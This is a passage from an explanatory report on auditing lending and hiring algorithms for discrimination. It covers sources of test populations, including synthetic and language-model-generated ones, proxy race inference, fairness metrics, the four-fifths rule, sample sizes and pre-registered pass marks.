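| Town two | 70% | 60% | 60% | 55% | 0.92 |

In town one, group A's approval rate is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65 per cent. The rule fails the four-fifths test there but passes it in town two, even though the lender treats people with equal scores alike in both towns.

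Gillis and Spiess found the same sensitivity in their Boston simulation. They divided the simulated borrowers into those from Suffolk County, which covers some of the more urban parts of the area, and those from more rural parts, then applied the same random forest to both groups. The predicted default risks for different racial groups were very similar in the rural areas but quite different in Suffolk County. The gap depends on how strongly race correlates with the borrowers' other recorded characteristics, which varies from place to place.

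### Six sources of test cases

| Source | Cost | Privacy | Realism | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past applicants | Low for the firm; outsiders need its consent | High risk | High for existing customers | Leaves out people who never applied |
| Public records | Low | Little added risk | Real people, but often old data with few variables | Wrong place or period; missing inputs |
| Recruited volunteers | High | Needs consent and secure storage | High for those who take part | Volunteers differ from applicants |
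| Real records with one trait altered | Low, once the tester has the records | Same as the original records | Some altered records are implausible | Cannot show gaps that come from real differences between groups |
| Statistically generated records | Low, but needs real data to start from | Lower risk, at some cost in accuracy | Totals are usually right, combinations less so | Weakens the correlations that cause a gap |
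| People invented by a language model | Very low | Little risk | Each person is plausible, but the group is too uniform | Stereotypes and missing kinds of people |

### Records of real people

A firm's past applications are the natural starting point because they contain the inputs its rule uses. But if a lender has always advertised in white suburbs, its few Black applicants may have unusually strong finances, and the test will show a smaller gap than the wider public would face. Gillis notes that about 7.1 million American households had no bank account in 2019, and that Black and Latino households were more than twice as likely as the average household to lack one.

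Past records also lack default outcomes for people who didn't receive a loan. A tester can compare approval rates without these outcomes, but can't tell whether the rule turns away good borrowers more often in one group. Some inputs are wrong, too. Gillis cites a federal study in which 21 per cent of consumers had a confirmed error in at least one of their three credit reports.

Public records, such as mortgage data, census samples and court files, let anyone repeat the test. But they seldom contain all the information a modern system uses, and they may not come from the place where it will be used. Discussing COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, Lopez-Paz and colleagues imagine that a link between postcode and reoffending in Broward County, Florida, might be reversed in Canyon County, Idaho. A test on the Florida records would miss the resulting errors in Idaho.

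Public résumés are scarcer than loan records, and a language model may have been trained on them. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, points out that outsiders lack a large set of résumés that is absent from training data and has a known correct ranking. Castleman therefore constructed résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified than another.

Recruiting volunteers is slower, but they can state their own protected characteristics. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025), in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, describe a campaign that asked European workers to donate anonymous CVs and give their age, gender, religion, origin and any disability. It collected 1,139 complete submissions in almost a year. Half came from women, but 78 per cent were in Spanish, and people who work at computers were over-represented compared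 with manual workers. Ethnic minorities and disabled people were also over-represented, which is useful in a discrimination test because small groups otherwise supply too few cases. The tester can reweight the results afterwards.

Saldivar and colleagues used the donated CVs, which they did not release, to build 1,730 synthetic ones. They shuffled employers and universities among donors with similar characteristics and required more than 20 matching CVs before generating a new one. A research assistant then rated each synthetic CV for coherence, and the team discarded those that scored below 4 out of 5. The discarded types include careers that the team accepts are possible, such as a chief executive later becoming an accounting assistant. Refugees and people returning to work after an illness can have such careers, so the team may have excluded the kinds of people whom a hiring system is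 especially likely to misjudge.

Testers who alter one trait in a record don't need new people. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 6,006 real job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who matched in education, work history, age and gender and differed only in name. Paired tests, including this one, would miss the gap in town one, which comes from credit scores. Some alterations produce odd records, such as a man's name on a CV that lists maternity leave.

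*Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses candidates who are partly real and partly invented. Their job sequences and durations are based on anonymised real careers, and the researchers added standard descriptions of each occupation from the US Department of Labor. The careers are therefore realistic, but résumés for the same occupation are likely to describe it in similar terms.

### Statistically generated records

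A tester who holds thousands of real loan files has to protect them from thieves. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, suggest that auditors generate artificial records from the real ones as soon as they receive them, then delete the originals. The method has three steps:

1. Count how often each value occurs, and how often values occur together for selected pairs of variables, such as sex and occupation.
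2. Add random noise to the counts, so that including or excluding any one person makes little difference to the result. This guarantee is called differential privacy.
3. Draw new, artificial people whose characteristics fit the noisy counts.

The choice of pairs in the first step matters most for discrimination. Yuan and Wang's software keeps only enough pairs to connect all the variables in a tree, preferring the strongest links. With 14 variables, it keeps 13 of the 91 possible pairs. It preserves any other correlation only through intermediate variables, which usually weakens that correlation.

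Yuan and Wang compared results on real and generated records. One of their models, a random forest, used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The gap between women and men in the share predicted to be high earners was 19.3 percentage points on the real records and 1.1 points on the generated ones. For another type of model on the same data, the gap was 17.2 points on real records and 0.5 on generated ones. The difference was smaller on COMPAS data, where the gap went from 13.1 points on real records to 8.1 on generated ones. Generated records can also make a gap look larger. The gap between women and men in false predictions of reoffending was 2.5 points on real records and 8.0 on generated ones.

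Yuan and Wang nevertheless conclude that synthetic data preserve fairness properties with reasonable accuracy, because the average difference across their measures was below 10 points for every model. That standard is too loose for most tests. An auditor with a tolerance of five points would fail the random forest on the real census records and pass it on the synthetic ones. Yuan and Wang also report that the results improved when they made the generator preserve the link between the protected characteristic and the outcome. A tester should also make it preserve the links between the protected characteristic and the inputs that matter most to the rule.

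Generated records can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) identify several causes in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*. A small group supplies fewer records, so its statistics are less certain. A simple generator may capture one group's patterns and miss another's more complicated ones. Noise added to protect privacy can also do more damage to small groups, since an error of ten people matters more in a count of 50 than in a count of 50,000. Andrey and colleagues tried fitting a separate generator to each group, which helps when the groups have different patterns but leaves each generator with less data.

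### Invented populations

In April 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million invented Korean adults. A statistical model generated their characteristics and a language model wrote descriptions of them. Two studies compared this population with official statistics.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, calculated the largest possible error in the share of any subgroup defined by sex, age and province. It was 1.81 percentage points compared with the official population register for April 2026, which includes Koreans living abroad, and 0.56 points compared with the 2024 census of Korean nationals, which does not. Both errors are small, but anyone claiming that an invented population matches official figures should name the figures and their date. Reweighting the invented people can correct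 most of this kind of error.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found much larger errors in the same dataset by looking at jobs. Women make up 10 per cent of machine operators and 19 per cent of managers in Korea, but 29 per cent and about 40 per cent in the dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between sex and occupation was 0.209 in the dataset instead of 0.362. The exact figure depends on how Bae sorted the job titles, but the association was too weak under each method. Part of the problem is that, according to Nvidia's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently of one another in the dataset. In the American version, women make up about half of construction labourers instead of about 4 per cent, an error of 46.5 percentage points.

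Errors like these can hide the gap a tester is looking for. Suppose a hiring program passes 60 per cent of CVs without a career break and 20 per cent of CVs with one. If 5 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women have taken a break, the program passes 58 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women. Now suppose an invented population, half men and half women, has the right total number of breaks but spreads them evenly, so that 25 per cent of each sex has taken one. The program then passes 50 per cent of both. Reweighting by age, sex and region would not restore the gap.

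When a language model invents the whole person, it may leave out some kinds of applicant. For *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), researchers asked a GPT model to write résumés. Every one described a recent graduate, so a tester couldn't use them to check for age discrimination or unfairness to people without degrees. The résumés for women's names also listed less experience than those for men's. If a tester used them to compare men and women, the results would reflect both how the hiring system treats them and the stereotypes of the model that wrote the résumés.

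Simulated people tend to be too alike. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated versions of real people varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 measures. Model-written text can also be too uniform. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) used 525 résumés from a language model alongside 1,175 real ones, and the real ones were less neatly structured and covered a wider range of work, including construction and fitness.

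Invented people are good enough for checking that the test software works, or for a paired test in which both members of each pair have the same flaws. Before using invented people to estimate a gap between groups, the tester should check whether the links between the protected characteristic and the most important inputs match those in real data. Running a simple rule with public code on both the invented sample and a small real one also helps. If the rule's gap differs between the two samples, the invented sample is unlikely to give the right gap for the system under test.

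### When nobody recorded race

Except in mortgage lending, American lenders generally have no record of applicants' race. The most reliable solution is a regulator's file of people who have stated their own race, but such a file is expensive to build.

Where the law allows it, a firm can invite its applicants to state their race. Some will decline, possibly because they expect discrimination. The tester should report results for these people as a separate group, to show whether they fare differently from the rest.

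The cheapest option is to infer race from surnames and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the share of each race among people with a given surname. It multiplies each share by the fraction of that race's whole population that lives in the person's area, then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

For example, suppose a person has a surname whose holders are 40 per cent Black and 60 per cent white, and lives in an area that is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the figures for each race gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the person has a 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.6) = 73 per cent chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live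 near one another.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked a version of the surname method that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. This version labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white, nearly a third. According to *STRATA* (2025), the surname method often labels members of racial minorities as white if they live in affluent areas, and it almost never identifies people outside the main racial categories.

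Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller, because each labelled group contains members of the other. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of Black applicants. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are white, the approval rate for that label is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65 per cent. If a tenth of the people labelled white are Black, the rate for that label is 78 per cent. The tester would report a gap of 13 points instead of 20.

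This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to who gets approved. If they are related, the measured gap can be too large instead. Xin and colleagues matched the voters with average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by self-reported race, but $3.42 higher by inferred race. Mixing the groups alone would have reduced the difference to $1.71. The measured difference was larger because the inference tends to assign people to the most common race in their neighbourhood, and premiums also vary by neighbourhood. The effect may be smaller for prices that depend less on location.

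In small-business lending, by contrast, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that errors in inferred race reduced the measured gap in loan approvals by 43 per cent. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) puts the gap at about 1.4 percentage points when race is inferred from surnames and addresses, and 2.3 points when it is estimated from images. Neither figure uses self-reported race, so the true gap could differ from both.

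Some testers give each person a probability of belonging to each group instead of a definite label. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that counts the person in the example above as 73 per cent Black and 27 per cent white. This protects people from being assigned a race by a company, but it does not remove the bias, since the underestimate in small-business lending came from a method that weights people this way.

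A tester who has to infer race should ask a random sample of the applicants for their actual race, then compare the gap calculated from inferred race with the gap calculated from their answers. If that is impossible, the tester should report a range for the gap. Xin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that surnames and addresses alone generally can't determine the exact gap, however many people are in the file.

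### National, local or deliberately difficult

The right test population depends on what the tester wants to know. Testing on a local population shows how a lender's rule would affect the communities it serves. A national population suits a product sold nationwide. However, a simple random sample of 2,000 people would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the country, so the tester can include extra people from small groups and then weight the results to match national proportions.

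Testing on a deliberately difficult population helps to find faults. Gillis and Spiess suggest choosing one in which other characteristics correlate strongly with race, or one that represents more vulnerable borrowers. For a hiring system, the population might include people with foreign qualifications, long illnesses or several part-time jobs. Like any adversarial test, this does not show how large the gap between groups will be in ordinary use. Lopez-Paz and colleagues would ask of every fairness claim which examples it is based on and who collected them.

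The two towns also show why a regulator needs a common file to compare firms. If each town had a different lender and both lenders used the same rule, they would report impact ratios of 0.69 and 0.92 on their own applicants. Firms' own figures are even harder to compare because, as Black and colleagues found, financial institutions test for discrimination in widely different ways.

A regulator can't tell from a common file whom a lender serves, because a lender might offer fair prices to everyone in the file and still avoid Black neighbourhoods. Gillis and Spiess accept that a regulator needs real lending records to detect this. A regulator that wants both a ranking of lenders and an estimate of local harm should run a separate test for each, report the results separately and keep the exact files secret.

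### When today's decisions change tomorrow's applicants

All these tests treat the population as fixed, but lending decisions can change it. Repaying a loan builds a better credit record, a chance that people who are refused may never get. Gillis warns that credit pricing relies on past records and can perpetuate past exclusion.

To study this, a tester can run the rule on a population, update each person according to the decision, and run it again. Take town one, where 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B have high scores, and compare two rules:

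- **Rule X** approves 75 per cent of people with high scores and 25 per cent of people with low scores.
- **Rule Y** approves 50 per cent of people with high scores and nobody with a low score.

In the first year both rules produce a 20-point gap in approval rates, with 65 and 45 per cent approved under rule X and 40 and 20 per cent under rule Y. Suppose that 80 per cent of low-score borrowers repay and then have high scores, and nobody else's score changes. Under rule X, a fifth of low scorers move up each year, so the gap falls to 16 points in the second year and to about 7 points after five rounds of lending. Under rule Y nobody moves up, and the gap stays at 20 points.

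The simulation should follow everyone in the town, including people who stop applying. If people with low scores give up after a refusal, the only applicants left under rule Y in the second year have high scores. The lender then approves half of the applicants from each group, and a test on that year's applications finds no gap. But 60 per cent of group B can't get a loan, compared with 20 per cent of group A.

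The results depend heavily on the assumptions about what happens to borrowers. If most low-score borrowers defaulted and the default further damaged their records, rule X could leave them worse off than a refusal would. Lenders have little evidence about whether the people they refused would have repaid. A tester should run the simulation with several repayment rates and report the rate at which the ranking of the two rules changes. A small trial that lends to a random sample of applicants whom the rule would refuse could narrow the range of plausible rates.

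## Measuring the gap and setting a pass mark

After running the system on the chosen people, the tester has a decision or a price for each of them. The tester then has to calculate the gap between groups, work out how much of it could be due to chance, and compare it with a limit. There are several defensible ways to measure the gap, and the same decision rule can look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

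### Five measures of the same gap

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its score labels 800 people in group A and 400 in group B as low risk, and the rest as high risk. In both groups, 5 per cent of low-risk people and 30 per cent of high-risk people would default. The lender approves everyone labelled low risk and refuses the rest. In the table, S(A) and S(B) are the two groups' selection rates.

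| Measure | Formula | What a tester can learn from it | This lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | S(A) − S(B) | How many people in every 100 the gap affects | 80% − 40% = 40 points |
| Impact ratio | Lower selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | Whether the disparity looks large enough to start a disparate-impact claim | 40 ÷ 80 = 0.50 |
| Error-rate gap | Share of good borrowers refused in B − same share in A | Whether people who would repay miss out more often in one group | 52.5% − 15.6% = 36.9 points |
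| Calibration gap | Default rate at a given score in A − default rate at that score in B | Whether a score means the same thing for both groups | 0 at both scores |
| Gap among similarly situated people | Average of S(A) − S(B) within each set of people who are alike | Whether the lender treats like people alike | 0, if equal scores make people alike |

The lender refuses high-risk applicants, 70 per cent of whom would have repaid. It therefore wrongly refuses 140 of the 900 people in group A who would repay, and 420 of the 800 in group B. It also makes the opposite error, approving 40 per cent of the future defaulters in group A and 10 per cent of those in group B.

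The lender is fair in the sense that a score means the same for everyone and people with equal scores get the same decision, but unfair in the sense that a good borrower's chance of a loan depends on their group. To refuse good borrowers in both groups equally often, it would have to approve about 70 per cent of high-risk applicants in group B and none in group A. Two people with the same score would then get different decisions because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

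Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2017 that conflicts like this are almost unavoidable. If a score is calibrated for both groups, then borrowers who repay, borrowers who default, or both will have different average scores in the two groups. The only exceptions are when the groups default equally often or the score predicts perfectly.

American law measures discrimination differently in job and credit cases. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, explain that plaintiffs in job cases use the ratio of selection rates. In credit cases, higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, and federal agencies have preferred evidence that controls for creditworthiness. The Supreme Court has never specified how to measure disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

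For scores and prices, lenders and courts sometimes use the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual values. The lender from the first section charges 6 per cent plus an extra point for credit scores below 650. Its groups pay 6.4 and 6.2 per cent on average, and the spread is about 0.45 points, so the standardized difference is also about 0.45. This figure lets a tester compare systems that use different scales, but it doesn't show the cost to customers. A tester should report that cost too, which for a gap of 0.2 points on a $300,000 mortgage is about $600 a year.

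### The four-fifths rule

In 1971, California's fair-employment commission convened a panel that drew up the four-fifths rule, and federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

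Agencies with limited staff used the four-fifths rule to decide which employers to look at. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* criticizes computer scientists for dropping this context and building the 0.8 threshold into fairness software as a "disparate impact" metric. In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove disparate impact, and judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

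The four-fifths rule has lost much of its official standing. The EEOC approved a final rule in December 2026 that rescinds the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). But vendors such as pymetrics have built the 0.8 threshold into their own checks, so testers will still encounter it.

The rule's ratio can be misleading when almost everyone or almost no one gets the favourable outcome. If a fraud detector clears 99 per cent of one group and 96 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.97, which passes easily, but the detector flags the second group four times as often (4 per cent against 1 per cent). If an employer hires 3 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.67, although the hiring rates differ by only one percentage point.

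The ratio also depends on the comparison group. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* points out that the software metric compares everyone with the majority, whereas the original rule uses the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer selects 30 per cent of the majority, 40 per cent of one minority and 28 per cent of another. The last group's ratio is 0.93 when compared with the majority, but 0.70 when compared with the most successful group.

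The rule works badly for prices. For the two groups that pay 6.4 and 6.2 per cent, the ratio is 0.97, but it falls to 0.50 if the tester leaves out the 6 per cent that everyone pays and compares only the average surcharges of 0.4 and 0.2 points. Neither version is obviously right. Gillis and Spiess chose not to use the rule for their stress test because credit pricing has no single criterion that people pass or fail. Scores raise a similar problem because the ratio depends on where the user sets the cut-off.

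### How much of the gap could be luck

Suppose a hiring program selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women. The impact ratio is 24 divided by 30, or 0.80, so the program just meets the four-fifths rule. The tester needs a large enough sample to tell whether the six-point gap would appear again with different applicants.

The usual yardstick is the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one random sample to the next. For 1,000 men and 1,000 women it is

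√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.020, or 2 points.

The gap is therefore about 3 standard errors from zero. If there were no real difference, luck would produce a gap this large less than once in 300 tests. With 100 people per group, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the same gap is only about 1 standard error from zero. Luck would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

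By convention, researchers call a result significant at the 5 per cent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The Supreme Court suggested a similar standard in 1977, when it wrote that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would be suspect. Tests of this kind can give conflicting results in borderline cases, and then the judge has to decide which test suits the facts.

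A tester should work out the sample size before starting. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap between 30 and 24 per cent, the number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 855.

The 0.84 corresponds to the 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call power. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, as the table shows for selection rates of about 30 per cent.

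| People per group | Smallest gap that a test will detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 26 points |
| 100 | 18 points |
| 500 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 5,000 | 2.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points |

These figures assume that every case is independent. If a tester makes 1,000 CVs from 20 templates, and the program's decisions on CVs from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 CVs give about as much information as 170 independent ones.

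Large samples create the opposite problem, because they can make even a small gap statistically significant. Someone testing software can easily run 100,000 cases per group. With that many, a gap between 30.0 and 29.5 per cent is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, so it is probably real, but few people would call it serious. The pass mark therefore needs a limit on the size of the gap as well as a significance test.

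The impact ratio is uncertain too. With 1,000 people per group, plausible values for a measured ratio of 0.80 range from about 0.69 to 0.93. The tester can be confident that the program selects men more often, but not whether the true ratio is above or below four-fifths.

### Why pairs need fewer cases

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for a man's or a woman's name, with these results:

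| | Woman selected | Woman rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Man selected** | 260 pairs | 40 pairs |
| **Man rejected** | 20 pairs | 680 pairs |

The program selects 300 of the 1,000 men and 280 of the 1,000 women, or 30 and 28 per cent. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the men and women as two separate samples, the standard error of the 2-point gap would be about 2 points, so the gap would be only about 1 standard error from zero.

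That calculation includes a lot of irrelevant luck, because one sample might happen to contain stronger candidates than the other. The pairs rule this out. In 940 of them the program treated both members the same, so those pairs reveal nothing about which sex it prefers. The other 60 would split about evenly if the name made no difference. They split 40 to 20, and the standard calculation, known as McNemar's test, gives

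z = (40 − 20) ÷ √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6.

The gap is now 2.6 standard errors from zero. A tester would need about 1,200 pairs, or 2,400 CVs, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like this one. Without pairing, the tester would need about 8,100 people in each group.

If a model's answers are partly random, some pairs will get different answers even though the name had no effect. Those differences should favour each sex about equally often, so they make a real gap harder to detect without creating a false one.

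A paired test needs a smaller sample, but it misses any gap that comes from real differences between the groups, such as career breaks. Measuring that gap still takes the larger sample.

### Choosing what to hold equal

With real applicants, a tester can use control variables to approximate a comparison of similarly situated people. For example, a regression can estimate the gap between men and women with the same education and experience. The result depends heavily on which controls the tester includes.

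The hiring program from the last section passes 58 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women because it penalises career breaks, which more women have taken. If the test also controls for career breaks, the 16-point gap disappears, although the program and its effect on women are the same. Among people without a break, 60 per cent of each sex pass, and among people with one, 20 per cent of each sex pass.

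This happens with any fixed rule that doesn't use the protected characteristic. Two people with the same inputs must get the same result, so if the tester controls for every input, the adjusted gap is always zero. Controlling for the model's score alone has the same effect. A poorly fitted regression can still show a gap because, for instance, a straight-line adjustment for credit score does not match a surcharge that starts abruptly at 650. That gap reflects the regression's poor fit more than the lender's conduct.

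The law professor Ian Ayres called this problem included-variable bias in a 2005 article on organ transplants, which Gillis and Spiess cite. Researchers who study disparate treatment usually worry about leaving out a control. If men have more experience and the tester ignores it, a legitimate preference for experience looks like a preference for men. In a test for disparate impact, adding a control can distort the result, because the control may itself be the practice that harms the group without good reason. Ayres proposes controlling only for factors that the decision-maker can justify.

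The two legal theories call for different lists of control factors. A tester looking for disparate treatment should control for everything the rule may lawfully use and check whether the protected characteristic still makes a difference. For disparate impact, the tester should control only for factors with an accepted justification, so career breaks would qualify only if the employer could show that they matter for the job.

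Evidence can settle part of this. If people with career breaks sell as much as their colleagues, nobody needs to argue about whether the employer may penalise them. But if they sell 2 per cent less in their first year back, somebody has to decide whether such a small difference is a good enough reason to reject applicants who are mostly women, and more data won't settle that. Official guidance has been limited. Gillis and Spiess cite a 1994 policy statement by several federal agencies, which suggested that the variables in mortgage disclosure data were not a complete list but did not supply one.

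Methods for adjusting the gap are improving. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes CONDOR, a method for testing systems that rank people by a secret formula. It removes from both the ranking and the protected characteristic whatever the accepted features can explain, then checks whether the remainders are still related. Because it can detect curved and irregular relationships, it should be less prone than a straight-line regression to the error described above. The tester still has to supply the list of accepted features.

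Ferrara also describes a way to look for biases that cancel out, as when a model favours women on one feature and penalises them on another. A second model, the inspector, is used to predict each person's group from how much each feature contributed to the first model's decision. Ferrara regards any success above chance as proof of unequal treatment, which seems too strong. If a lender scored everybody on income alone and average incomes differed by race, the inspector could predict race better than chance from income's contribution, even though the lender applied one formula to everyone. The method is better for showing testers where to look than for proving unequal treatment.

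### When a score predicts less well for some groups

Lending studies often control for credit scores. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet successfully challenged credit scores under disparate-impact law. According to the newsletter Open Banker, supporters of this control argue that gaps in approval rates mostly reflect wider inequality, which credit models can't be expected to correct. In their view, a model is fair if it refuses Black and white applicants with similar scores about equally often.

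That reasoning assumes that a score is equally informative about everyone. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted minority applicants' later defaults 7 to 9 per cent less well than other applicants'. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, describe such a score as having differential validity, meaning that its correlation with the later outcome, such as default, is weaker for one group than for another.

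A lender can have this problem even if it approves both groups at the same rate. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 would default, and half of each group has a high score. In group A, 5 per cent of high scorers and 35 per cent of low scorers would default. In group B, where the score is less informative, the figures are 15 and 25 per cent. A lender that approves only high scorers approves half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But it refuses 47 per cent of the applicants who would repay in group B, against 41 per cent in group A, and approves three times as many applicants who would default in group B.

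Checking calibration would expose this lender, because a high score means a 5 per cent risk in one group and 15 per cent in the other. But the check can miss a worse case, in which a model gives every member of group B the group's average risk of 20 per cent. That model would be perfectly calibrated for group B but useless for telling its members apart. A tester should therefore measure how well the score separates good borrowers from bad ones within each group.

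Caro and colleagues attribute weaker predictions to discrimination, missing data and models that fit disadvantaged groups badly. For example, people whom lenders shut out in the past have thinner credit records, so a model has less data about them. They argue that American regulators have looked almost entirely at approval rates and prices, which has let harmful practices persist and discouraged better models. A new model might identify many more good borrowers in a minority group without closing the approval gap, and the lender would get little recognition for that improvement if regulators tested only approval rates.

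Some evidence suggests that better models can help. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a standard credit score with a machine-learning model of default. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it worked better with poor data, and these groups' standing improved as a result.

Caro and colleagues list two difficulties for future work: validity can conflict with other measures of fairness, and someone has to measure loan outcomes. Measuring outcomes is hard before release because nobody has yet borrowed under the new rule, and past records leave out the people a lender refused. *How Costly is Noise?* dealt with the missing records for mortgages by checking whether rejected applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, defaults on other loans were closely related to defaults on mortgages.

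Differential validity is useful alongside the selection rate but should not replace it. A score that predicts about equally well for both groups can still leave one with half as many loans, as the first lender's did. A firm could also equalise validity by making its predictions worse for the group it predicts more accurately, so the tester should report accuracy for each group as well as the difference.

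### Small groups and many comparisons

A hiring program might treat women and Black applicants well on average but treat Black women badly. The tester has to examine combinations of traits to find out, and the groups soon become small. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups. Even if 2,000 applicants were divided evenly, each group would have 50 people, too few to detect a gap smaller than about 26 percentage points.

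The impact ratio is especially misleading here. Suppose a program selects people fairly, at a rate of 30 per cent, and the tester compares ten groups of 50. By luck, the highest selection rate among the groups will typically be about 40 per cent and the lowest about 20 per cent. Their ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires, even though the program is fair.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), part of Ferrara's thesis, proposes using the standard error for large groups, much as above, and Bayesian statistics for small ones. The Bayesian method gives a range of plausible selection rates that stays valid at any sample size and approaches the standard result as the group grows. For instance, if a program selects 2 people from a group of 12, a simple Bayesian calculation puts the true rate between about 5 and 45 per cent. Ferrara uses the term "no-power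 zone" for the range of gaps that a group is too small to reveal. The practical advice is to publish the smallest detectable gap for each group, so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for a lack of discrimination.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if the system is fair. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent among the comparisons, so each one has to be significant at the 0.25 per cent level, which requires a gap of about 3 standard errors. The gap between 30 and 24 per cent with 1,000 people per group would be borderline, and to detect it as reliably the tester would need about 1,630 people per group instead of 855.

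That correction makes real gaps in small groups even harder to find. A sensible compromise is to base the verdict on a few comparisons, such as men with women and each racial group with the most successful one, and apply the correction only to those. The tester can then examine the combinations with a looser standard and collect more cases wherever a result looks suspicious. This is easy with invented applicants, since the tester can make another 1,000 pairs for any group, but it may be impossible with real records.

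### Fixing the pass mark before the test

A tester who chooses the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that supports the verdict they want. For example, the first lender in this section could advertise its calibration while its critics cite its impact ratio. To prevent this, the tester should write down the measure, groups, controls, tolerance and sample size in advance, and give someone else a dated copy.

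The tolerance is a judgement about how much disparity is acceptable, which statistical formulas can't supply. A regulator might base it on the harm to customers, measured for example in dollars per year, or on the gap that existing practice produces. For yes-or-no decisions, setting limits on both the difference and the ratio would catch cases that one limit alone would miss, like the fraud detector above. In a paired test the tolerance should be close to zero, because firms have very little legal room to treat two otherwise identical people differently.

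The tester then calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured gap to 1.96 above it. The system passes only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and fails only if the whole interval lies outside. Drug regulators use a similar approach for generic medicines: the interval for the amount of drug that reaches the blood, relative to the original, has to lie between 80 and 125 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 points in either direction, the approach gives these verdicts:

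| Selection rates | People per group | Gap and 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 18% | 1,000 | 12 points (8.3 to 15.7) | Fail |
| 30% and 24% | 1,000 | 6 points (2.1 to 9.9) | Inconclusive |
| 30% and 24% | 100 | 6 points (−6.3 to 18.3) | Inconclusive |
| 30% and 29% | 2,000 | 1 point (−1.8 to 3.8) | Pass |

Testers most often go wrong in the third case. The gap is not statistically significant, so a company could truthfully say that the test "found no significant difference", but the data are compatible with an 18-point gap. If a lack of significance counted as a pass, testing fewer people would make a pass more likely.

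Proving that a gap is small takes more people than detecting a large one. Suppose a lender approves about 30 per cent of applicants and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of a pass, the tester needs about 1,800 people per group if the true gap is zero, and about 3,600 if it is 2 points. A developer who wants a pass therefore has a reason to pay for a large test.

The plan should also specify when the test ends. A tester who checks the results after every tenth of the sample, and stops as soon as a gap looks significant, will wrongly find one in about 19 per cent of tests of a fair system instead of 5 per cent. Similarly, a company that keeps adding cases until its system passes could pass an unfair system by chance. If the tester wants to check early, the plan can set a stricter standard for each check. It should also specify how to treat cases that the system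 refuses to answer, because dropping them could remove much of the measured gap.

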